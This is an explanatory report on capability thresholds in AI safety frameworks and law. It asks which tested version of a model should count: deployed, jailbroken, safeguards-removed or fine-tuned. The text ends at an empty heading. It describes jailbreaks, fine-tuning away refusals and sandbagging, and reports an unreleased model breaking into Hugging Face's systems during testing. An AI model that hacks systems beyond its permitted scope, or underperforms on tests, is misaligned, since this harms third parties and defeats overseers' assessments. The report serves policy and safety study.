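# Which version of an AI model should count when capability thresholds trigger regulation

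## Capability thresholds and the versions of a model that can be tested

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model that triggers a duty for its developer. The duty may be to add stronger protections, to notify an authority, or to halt development or release. Most thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. Developers set them out in documents usually called safety frameworks, which companies began publishing voluntarily in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks then existing. Lawmakers have since adopted the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI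 has its signatories define risk tiers in terms of what a model can do.

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, lists capability, the computing power used in training, estimated risk, and specific harmful outcomes as things a threshold could measure. Training compute is the easiest to measure but only a loose guide to danger. Risk is what people care about, but it is very hard to estimate. Capability is easier to measure than risk and a better guide to danger than compute, and developers now use it more than any other measure in their cyber thresholds.

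Capability thresholds raise a difficulty that compute thresholds avoid. Switching off a model's safeguards changes its score on a test of hacking or virology but not the amount of computing power that went into it, so the same model can land on either side of a capability threshold depending on how testers set it up. Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a model, including trained refusals, programs that block harmful requests, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model to show what it can do. The elicitation state is the set of conditions under which they test it: which safeguards are active, and what prompting, tools, training and computing power the model gets.

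### What crossing a threshold sets off

OpenAI's model Astra is an example from cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

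On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, which it had not yet released, met the Critical threshold. OpenAI restricted the model's network and tool access, better protected its weights (the trained parameters), monitored all its agentic uses for risky actions, and paused internal work that did not meet the new security requirements. By September 1, the company had firmer evidence. Astra had built a chain of exploits that started when a browser opened a web page and ended with commands running on the host computer. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

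Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that most frameworks use roughly the same threshold for biology, which is whether a model can significantly help people with little scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources open to them. Anthropic's version, CB-1, also covers chemical weapons and concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For models at this level, Anthropic blocks harmful requests in real time, controls who may have an exemption, rewards people who report weaknesses, responds rapidly to new ways round the safeguards, and secures the weights against theft, according to the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models. A higher threshold, CB-2, is whether a model could stand in for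 one of the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon.

Both companies acted before they were certain. Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passed CB-1, and treated the model as though it did. *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that in May 2025 Anthropic also put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 before determining whether the model needed them. A more formal way to handle the same doubt is a safety margin, which means that a developer must act when a model is still a certain distance below the threshold, in case the test missed some of its ability.

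### From the public product to the fine-tuned model

The as-deployed version is the model as ordinary users get it, with all safeguards on. Some safeguards are trained into the model, such as refusing certain requests. Others are separate programs, such as classifiers that check the traffic between user and model for harmful content and intervene when they find it. When a classifier is triggered on Claude Fable 5, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, as Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A biology test run on the deployed product would therefore score a mixture of two models.

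"As deployed" is also ambiguous, since developers now sell the same model under different conditions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for cyber defenders, called Daybreak Blue. The versions these vetted customers get fall somewhere between the public product and a model with no safeguards.

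A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. The attacker has the same access as any other customer and does not alter the model. Many jailbreaks work only for a narrow kind of request. Those that work across a wide range of harmful requests are called universal jailbreaks. A jailbroken model's test score is hard to interpret because it depends on the model, its safeguards, and the attacker's skill and patience.

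Testers can avoid that last dependence by using a safeguards-removed version, which rarely or never refuses and has no blocking classifiers. Laboratories often call it "helpful-only". Normally only the developer can make one, by omitting or undoing the training that teaches refusal. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes keeping such a model for testing as good practice, on the grounds that standard safety training hides abilities that even attackers with few resources could reach. In practice, the degree of removal varies. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, yet refusals still lowered its scores on some biology tests, so the company took several scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which also refused occasionally.

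Why refusals matter so much to a score is easiest to see as arithmetic. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a study of models whose weights are public, estimates a model's effective dangerous capability as the product of two rates:

effective capability = compliance × accuracy

Removing the safeguards sharply increased how often the model complied with dangerous requests, but barely changed its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous material. On this evidence, refusal training hides knowledge without deleting it.

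Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can strip out refusals, which only brings the model to the safeguards-removed state. One of the training sets used for this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* had just 51 harmful examples. Fine-tuning can also raise the model's skill at a task, for example by training it on many solved hacking problems, and the result may be able to do things that the original could not do under any prompt. Anyone can download and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so any competent user can fine-tune it. With a closed model, outsiders can fine-tune only as far as the developer lets them, unless they steal the weights. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes fine-tuning as an appropriate testing step where the company will release the weights.

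### Tools and computing power during the test

Two further settings can vary within each of these states. One is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and the ability to work through many steps. A bare model asked to break into a server can only write text about it, but with a scaffold it can run a command, read the output, note what failed and try something else. A basic scaffold might offer little more than a command line, while a better one might keep a running plan, call specialist hacking tools and check the model's work.

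The other setting is how much computing power the model gets while it works, as opposed to during training. Testers can let it reason for longer before it answers, or let it try many times. Repetition alone makes a large difference when success is easy to recognise, as when a program tries to get into a system. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A reported success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

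Under-elicitation occurs when testing shows less ability than users or attackers could later obtain. It can come from a poor scaffold, too few attempts or refusals that the testers mistook for inability. It can also come from sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability in a test. Even a thorough test can become inadequate after a model's release, because outsiders find better prompts and tools. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for later improvements in technique, or treating results as valid only for a limited time.

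### One model, five scores

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a framework sets its cyber threshold at solving 50% of a fixed set of hacking tasks, and testers run one model through the set five times. The first three runs use the same basic scaffold. The fourth uses a better scaffold, and the fifth keeps that scaffold but fine-tunes the model for hacking. The right-hand column shows the result if the framework adds a safety margin of ten percentage points, so that the developer must act at 40% or above.

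| Version tested (all figures invented) | Score | Duty at 50%? | Duty with a ten-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 4% | No | No |
| Jailbroken | 31% | No | No |
| Safeguards removed, basic scaffold | 44% | No | Yes |
| Safeguards removed, better scaffold | 53% | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuned, better scaffold | 61% | Yes | Yes |

The results in the first three rows differ only because the model complies at different rates; its skill is the same in all three. With the basic scaffold, it solves 44% of the tasks it attempts. As deployed, it attempts only about 9% of the tasks, so it solves 4% of them overall. With the jailbreak, it attempts about 70% and solves 31% overall.

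The model crosses the threshold when testers improve its scaffold, not when they remove its safeguards. Testers who only removed every refusal and classifier would report a score of 44%, which triggers no duty, but a few weeks of work on the scaffold would raise the same model's score to 53%. A rule that only requires testing without safeguards therefore does not settle the result here, although adding a ten-point margin would. Whether 44% counts as under-elicitation depends on whether anyone outside the company could obtain a version without safeguards and build the better scaffold. Similarly, the version that scores 61% may never exist outside the laboratory if the weights stay closed and secure.

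Real thresholds are seldom this precise. Most are described in words rather than as percentages, and developers judge whether a model meets them using several kinds of evidence, including automated tests, expert opinion and trials in which novices attempt a task with and without the model. The version tested still matters, but its effect is harder to see when the result depends on judgement. When Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, it said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

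### Triggering a duty and permitting release

Arguments about which version counts often concern two separate decisions. The first is whether the model has reached the threshold that places a duty on the developer. The second is whether the model may be released to users once the developer has fulfilled that duty. This second decision depends on residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are applied.

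Astra shows how much an assessment can depend on which version of a model is considered. OpenAI found that the model met its highest cyber threshold and delayed parts of its development and release. It then judged that the strengthened safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch on September 3, two days after the company had confirmed the Critical rating. The two judgments are consistent because they concern different versions. The benchmark scores that OpenAI published in support of the rating came from the model with Daybreak Blue access, not the default product, while the case for release rested on the refusals, classifiers and monitoring that ordinary users would encounter.

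In some frameworks, crossing a threshold triggers a set list of safeguards or security measures. Others require a second assessment, after the safeguards are in place, of whether the developer can responsibly deploy the model. Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if it already has the necessary protections.

In the invented example, a developer could take 53% as the score that triggers the duty, build its safeguards, and then use the 4% and the 31% to decide on release. It might conclude that 31% is still too high, or that the jailbreak takes so much work that few people would manage it. A regulator could accept the developer's choice of version for the trigger but reject its choice for release. The version that counts may therefore differ between the two decisions, and someone who cites the 4% to show that no duty arose is using a figure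 that is more relevant to release.

The debate has three main positions. Some argue that the deployed version should count, with the safeguards that ordinary users face. Others argue that the version with safeguards removed should count, tested with strong elicitation. A third view is that testers should match the elicitation state to what realistic attackers could do, given their access, skill and resources.

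## What developers' safety frameworks require

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon define their thresholds by what a model can do before safeguards are applied, and consider safeguards only when deciding whether to release it. Microsoft, Meta and xAI consider safeguards earlier, so a refusal or a filter can change the level they assign to a model. Anthropic's approach used to be much like OpenAI's, but it substantially rewrote its policy in 2026, and its thresholds no longer come with a prescribed test.

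Developers revise these frameworks often, so the dates matter. Anthropic was on version 2.2 when METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025, and it issued five more versions between February and July 2026. The table below uses the July text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI still uses version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025. For the other five companies, the table gives the terms that METR compared. Some of those entries may be out of date, because all five frameworks provide for updates and California's Senate Bill 53 took effect a month after the comparison. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

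| Framework | Version tested | Fine-tuning | Scaffold | Attacker assumed | Where safeguards count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Thresholds name none | Thresholds name none | Thresholds name none | People with a basic technical background; at the higher biology level, a well-resourced team | Mainly release |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Negligible refusals, highest settings | If attackers will have the access, as with released weights | Best available | The adversary in each threat model, such as a novice | Release |
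| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Ability "absent mitigation measures" | Only a general reference to augmentations | Suitable scaffolding | For CBRN, actors with low to medium resources | Release |
| Meta | A version prepared to suit the planned release | Depends on the planned release | Tools the attacker might use | Small low-skilled cells up to well-resourced experts | Threshold and release |
| Microsoft | Full ability, then the model with mitigations | Yes, for the ability under test | Yes, with tools | Low-skilled actors up to experts with PhDs | Risk level and release |
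| Amazon | Outer bounds of ability, then the model with safeguards | No specific rule | No specific rule | For CBRN, a non-expert | Release |
| xAI | The model with safeguards | No elicitation commitment | No elicitation commitment | Malicious users in general | The release criterion itself |

### OpenAI's instructions to its testers

OpenAI gives some of the most exact instructions. Its tests should approximate everything that the adversary in a given threat model could get out of the model, aiming to match "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". Testers therefore use the highest-capability settings, the best scaffolds available at the time, and a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" on the dangerous tasks, which may mean building a separate variant.

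OpenAI removes refusals in every case, but adjusts any extra training to the access it expects attackers to have. It gives the example of fine-tuning a model whose weights it will release. One possible reason for the difference is that a customer with a good jailbreak gets something close to a model that never refuses, while making a closed model more skilled requires access that the developer controls.

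For the invented model that scored from 4% to 61% on a set of hacking tasks, OpenAI's testers would use the 53% score, which came from the version with no refusals and the better scaffold. They would need the 61% score only if outsiders would be able to fine-tune the model.

OpenAI reassesses a model already on the market when it changes the deployment conditions so much that its earlier report on the model no longer applies, for example by enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights. If a model fell short of the High threshold, versions that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from it ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to think that their ability has risen significantly, so the rule relies heavily on someone noticing the rise.

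OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model, each with a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The score alone does not decide whether it has. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. If a model might be sandbagging, OpenAI can either find an elicitation method that overcomes it or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability.

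OpenAI considers safeguards at the next step, when staff write a second report listing the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the residual risk. For malicious users, staff can argue that the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch people before they do too much damage, or that only trustworthy people will have access. These arguments affect whether OpenAI may release a High model, but they cannot lower its classification.

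OpenAI may relax the safeguards it requires if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. To do so, it must announce the change, stay more protective than the other company, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. The capability rating of OpenAI's model would stay the same.

### Google DeepMind and Amazon

Google DeepMind defines its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Safeguards therefore do not count when deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. The first CBRN level is based on how much additional harm actors with low to medium resources could be expected to do compared with a world without generative AI.

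Google DeepMind is less specific than OpenAI about elicitation. It tries to give the model suitable scaffolding and other augmentations so that the test covers the systems people are likely to build with it. This is less demanding than approximating the high end of what attackers might do. It also doesn't specify how testers should handle refusals. A team that tested the ordinary model, refusals included, with excellent tools would struggle to reconcile the result with a threshold defined in the absence of mitigations, but it would not be breaking an explicit instruction like OpenAI's.

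Amazon separates the two decisions more visibly than the others because it tests twice. Its testers first look for the outer bounds of the model's dangerous abilities. If the model crosses a threshold, the development team adds safeguards and testers examine the model again with them. Finding that the safeguards work does not reverse the finding that the model crossed the threshold. It is less clear how hard Amazon looks for the outer bounds. The phrase "outer bounds" would justify fine-tuning and using the best available scaffold, but a company could also claim to have found the bounds after much less work.

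Crossing a capability threshold has lighter consequences at Amazon than at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. By METR's count, eight of the twelve policies contained conditions for halting development. Amazon's and xAI's contained conditions for halting deployment but not development. This difference affects how much the choice of version matters, because a developer that may have to stop training or lock down an unreleased model needs to know what the model can do before any product safeguards exist. If the developer only has to decide whether to release the model, a test of the finished product tells it more of what it needs to know.

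### Microsoft's two uses of one scale

Microsoft asks for very thorough elicitation. Its testers should fine-tune the model for the ability being tested, improve its prompts, connect it to the most helpful tools, and extrapolate the results to the resources that attackers in the threat model would have. For the invented model, this suggests using the 61% figure, which is higher than the one OpenAI would use if the model's weights were closed.

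Microsoft's risk levels don't fit well with this. The company rates each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical. For CBRN, a model is low risk if it gives only information already public or "does not respond" to questions about developing and delivering an attack. Read on its own, this definition would give the same rating to a model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses to, and a model that cannot explain it at all.

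The two passages can be reconciled because Microsoft may rate a model twice. If the first rating is high or critical, Microsoft adds mitigations and rates the model again, aiming for low or medium. Microsoft wants to see refusals in the second round, so it makes sense for the scale to count them toward a lower rating. In the first round, elicitation should have removed most refusals, and a model that still doesn't answer after fine-tuning probably has little of the capability being tested.

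I would still count the wording as a weakness, because the same word then describes two very different models.

A "low" rating can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that Microsoft has trained the model not to use it. Readers of a published rating need to know which round of evaluation it came from.

### Meta and xAI

Meta defines its thresholds by risk. The critical threshold applies when a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic scenarios, and Meta stops development if it cannot mitigate that risk. Meta specifies the type of attacker in these scenarios. In one, small cells with low or moderate skill succeed at complex laboratory work. In another, a well-resourced group of experts obtains a high-impact biological agent and scales up production.

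Meta tests a version of the model suited to the planned release, taking account of the tools and scaffolds that a particular attacker might use. Of the seven approaches, this comes closest to matching the test to realistic attackers. The same weights can receive different ratings depending on the planned release. Classifiers on a hosted product may greatly reduce the risk, but anyone who can download the model can run it without them. The approach works as long as the release goes to plan, but if someone stole the weights of a model that Meta had rated as a product with safeguards, the rating would no longer describe the stolen model.

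xAI has the simplest rule. It accepts a model for deployment if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. In terms of the formula from *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, where effective capability is compliance multiplied by accuracy, xAI's rule limits only compliance:

compliance < 0.05

As deployed, the hypothetical model attempted about 9% of its hacking tasks. If those tasks were xAI's restricted queries, the model would exceed the 5% compliance limit and fail. A stricter filter that cut the figure to 4% would let it pass, with its skill unchanged. An improvement in skill would not affect the result either. Suppose two models each attempt 5% of the tasks. If one solves 44% of the tasks it attempts and the other solves 88%, they solve 2.2% and 4.4% of the whole set. Both would get the same score on xAI's measure, although the second would be far more useful to anyone who got past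 its refusals.

An outsider with a suitable set of questions and ordinary access to the product could check compliance with xAI's rule, whereas testing a version without refusals normally requires the developer's help. But the rule uses a rate per query, which understates what a persistent user might get. xAI also relies heavily on benchmark scores, so the answer rate is not its only evidence. Its policy does not promise to look for the model's full ability. METR found such a promise in seven of the twelve policies, including those of all the other companies compared here.

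### OpenAI's change of rule between 2023 and 2025

OpenAI once used a single scale for both purposes too. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set four levels for each category of danger, from low to critical, and gave every model one score before mitigation and another after. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after mitigation was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. The score before mitigation mattered for security, because a dangerous model is worth stealing even if it refuses harmful requests.

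Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work. It kept High and Critical, which now describe only a model's capability, so a High model stays High regardless of its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether those safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

This makes the published label much easier to interpret, but the release rule has become vaguer, since nobody can look up what counts as sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new text, praised its clearer thinking about how evaluations and mitigations fit together, but objected that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". That criticism seems fair, though the old rule was less firm than it looked, because somebody still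 had to decide what score a model deserved after mitigation.

The fine-tuning requirement also became narrower. In 2023 OpenAI planned to test versions fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse, with no mitigations in place, to see the worst known case. Version 2 ties fine-tuning to expected access. For a closed model, this lowers the relevant figure in the invented example from 61% to 53%. The narrower rule is reasonable if the weights stay secure. OpenAI does require stronger security for High models during development, and the capability test now depends on that security.

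### Anthropic's change from a prescribed test to an argument

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to first check whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. One sign was a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). Another was the passage of six months, on the reasoning that new fine-tuning and elicitation techniques would have accumulated. An unchanged model could therefore need a new assessment only because people had become better at using it.

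For the full assessment, Anthropic assumed that attackers might jailbreak the model or steal its weights. It therefore promised to test models without the safety mechanisms, such as harmlessness training, that could hide dangerous abilities. It also promised to consider how much more capable a realistic attacker could make a model through scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting.

Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If it could not, it would treat the model as having reached it. Anthropic would then separately assess whether its safeguards could withstand persistent attempts at misuse and whether the weights were secure against theft by non-state actors.

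Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) called a "comprehensive rewrite", replaced much of this in February 2026. In version 3.4, the company says it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It instead asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low and lets them choose how to make it. Anthropic also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

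The thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contain no equivalent of the old promise to test without safety mechanisms. Such a requirement could still be elsewhere in the policy, in the rules for the new Risk Reports or in an appendix. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 show that the company continued the practice after the rewrite.

Version 2.2 treated the attacker's versions of the model (jailbroken, or stolen and fine-tuned) as reasons to test without safeguards. They still appear in version 3.4's thresholds table, but as outcomes that safeguards and security have to prevent. For the lower biology threshold, a developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either through the product or by stealing the weights. For the higher one, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably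 or to cause catastrophic harm with stolen or modified weights.

The assumed attacker has also changed. The higher CBRN threshold in version 2.2 concerned state programmes with moderate resources and teams of experts. Its successor concerns a team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. Such a team could afford to build a good scaffold, and if it had the weights, it could fine-tune them. A test meant to reflect its abilities would need much more than a refusal-free model and a simple prompt.

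Two other thresholds in version 3.4 depend partly on how people use the model. One covers AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets, that people rely on heavily, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Access and reliance depend on deployment, so a tester cannot determine whether a system meets this threshold by examining the weights alone. The other covers the automation of AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. The cost limit makes the first condition depend partly on how much computing power the model needs, so a model that could do the work only at a hundred times the cost would not meet it.

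At that research threshold, Anthropic also recommends that developers guard against their own staff, because internal tools have fewer restrictions than the public product and an insider might modify the model without permission. The as-deployed version that customers get is therefore irrelevant to the risk from an employee with that access.

Replacing a prescribed test with an argument makes the policy more adaptable but harder to enforce. A fixed test would probably have become outdated, but an outsider could ask whether Anthropic had tested a version without safety mechanisms and expect a yes or a no. The strength of an argument is a matter of opinion, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment looks like. Anthropic would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, it aims to have independent experts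 review its Risk Reports.

### OpenAI's text for regulators

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI introduced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). It sorts dangerous abilities into three tiers, and for cyberattacks and biology the upper two largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework*. It also covers much smaller harms, including risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

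The newer text is less exact about elicitation. Its chapter on risk assessment has no counterpart to the earlier instructions about negligible refusals and the best available scaffolds. OpenAI again treats a single round of testing as a lower bound, and now says it applies safety margins, such as treating a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule that out. It counts safeguards when assessing residual risk, which it uses to decide whether to deploy the model.

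OpenAI's clearest promise about which version of a model to test appears in its *Preparedness Framework*, which is voluntary. This could matter because Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under that law, and OpenAI has designated a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as that framework. The company says that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach, and the two documents together describe its practices.

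### The revision OpenAI announced in August 2026

OpenAI has since said it would revise the *Preparedness Framework* to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company gave two reasons for tightening its controls: Astra's possible Critical rating, and an incident in which an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the model's hacking ability. OpenAI gave no date for the revision and did not mention any change to elicitation.

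The Hugging Face incident helps explain that emphasis. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that monitoring was not running on the model because the company had underestimated its capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. The danger came from a version that no customer could use, during the kind of testing that a framework requires. Better elicitation might have warned OpenAI sooner, but it would also have meant running a more capable model with fewer restraints, so the security of the test environment has become part of the problem.

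In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but on September 1 it gave Astra that rating using version 2's definition. On September 28, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It also said that it was still working on a framework to codify its practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, covers sandboxes during research, monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse after release. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new *Preparedness Framework*, so the April 2025 wording on refusals, scaffolds and fine-tuning remains in place.

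## What laws require and government evaluators do

The European Union's code of practice has the most detailed rules on the elicitation state of any law or official code for frontier models, though signing it is voluntary. California requires large developers to publish their thresholds but lets them decide how to test models against those thresholds. The US government has its own classified cyber threshold. Government evaluators in the United States and Britain rely on developers' voluntary cooperation, but developers do give them versions with safeguards reduced or switched off.

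| Rule or body | Who sets the threshold | Version tested | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer, in advance | Elicitation at least matches relevant attackers and expected use; separate tests of safeguards | Optional way to show compliance with a binding law |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | The developer | The developer's choice | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | The developer's choice | Takes effect in January 2027 |
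| US order of June 2, 2026 | Federal agencies, in a classified process | Not public | Voluntary for developers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests without setting one | Includes versions with safeguards reduced or removed | Voluntary agreements |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests without setting one | Cyber safeguards off; separate tests of safeguards | Voluntary |

### The European code

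The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, so training compute largely determines which providers must test their models. What they must do next depends on the capabilities found in testing. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

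The Act describes the duties broadly, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the detail. A developer that doesn't sign the Code, as Meta chose not to in 2025, must still comply with the Act some other way. Even for signatories, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the Act itself. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could request information, obtain access to models and order recalls starting August 2, 2026. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a signatory of the Code tested a model badly, the AI Office would have to argue that the company had breached its duties under the Act. Evidence that the company departed from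 the Code would probably support that argument but not settle it.

Under Measure 4.1, signatories define tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable, describe what a model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories may also use other criteria, such as a model's tendency to deceive or an estimate of the risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers choose how much risk to accept but must do so in advance, so they cannot simply relax the standard as a release approaches. They can still amend their frameworks but must record what they changed and why.

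A tier works much like the High and Critical levels in OpenAI's framework. The developer lists in advance the mitigations each tier requires, and may proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Unlike Google DeepMind's definition, Measure 4.1 does not specify whether a tier refers to the model with or without safeguards, so this has to be determined from the rules on testing.

### Attackers and expected use in Appendix 3

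Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises under-elicitation and sandbagging, for example by adjusting test-time computing power, rate limits, scaffolds, tools and prompts, or by fine-tuning the model. At minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the developer's risk scenarios and the context in which people will use the model, for example by giving it an equivalent scaffold.

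Expected use includes integrations the developer is planning or considering. It also includes integrations people already use with similar models, if the developer knows of them and cannot rule out similar use of its own model. A company that offers only a chat window would therefore need to test its model as a coding agent if it knew customers ran comparable models that way and might do the same with its own.

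The minimum for misuse actors is more open to argument because developers write the scenarios themselves. Measure 2.2 calls only for an appropriate number of scenarios in appropriate detail. A developer could imagine a well-funded team that has stolen the weights and can fine-tune them, which would justify using the 61% score for the hypothetical model that scored from 4% to 61% on hacking tasks. Another developer could imagine a lone novice, assume the novice could not manage a jailbreak, and might then try to defend using the 4% score.

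That defence would be weak, because matching the attacker is only a minimum and the general requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation still applies. Appendix 3.4 also entitles testers to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, and to engineering help to find and fix refusals that artificially lower a score. Together, these passages favour testing capability without safeguards, but the Code mentions a helpful-only version "if it exists" and does not oblige anyone to build one. OpenAI's instructions are stricter on this point.

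Measure 4.1 requires signatories to set a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment, and the chance that someone bypasses the safeguards. The Code requires the margin to suit the risk but doesn't specify its size. In the invented example, a five-point margin would have been too small for the score of 44% to trigger a duty to act.

These detailed testing rules apply to the full assessment that a developer must complete before putting a model on the market. During development, the developer can use "lighter-touch" evaluations that need not follow Appendix 3, although worrying results should lead to more thorough ones. An unreleased model can therefore go for some time without being tested to the Code's full standard. This is a particular weakness for cyber risks, because the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems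 had not been released.

### How the Code treats safeguards

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are robust enough under attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. Jailbreaks are the main concern for a closed model that customers cannot fine-tune, while safeguards on an open-weight model have to keep working even if users retrain it. Refusal training alone is unlikely to meet that standard because fine-tuning easily removes it.

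Under Appendix 3.3, developers must test a safeguard more thoroughly the more they rely on it. If a model can give real help with a biological weapon and the case for release depends on one classifier, that classifier needs a much harder test than it would on a model with little biological ability. Developers must also consider whether anyone has already defeated the safeguard and how likely it is to become less effective.

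The results go into a report for the AI Office. Measure 7.3 requires this report to compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk with the model fully elicited, explain how testers elicited the model, and show how scores differ between versions and test settings. Measure 7.1 also requires a description of every version on the market and how their mitigations differ, which would cover an arrangement like Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. For the invented model, the AI Office should be able to see the 4% beside the 53% or 61%, so a developer could not use the lower figure to hide the higher one.

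Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares Appendix 3.2 with what eight companies have publicly reported doing. The reported practices include flexible limits on how much text a model could generate in cyber tests, and weapons-related results based on five attempts at each task. These details are useful but don't establish which attacker the testers were trying to match.

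### California and New York

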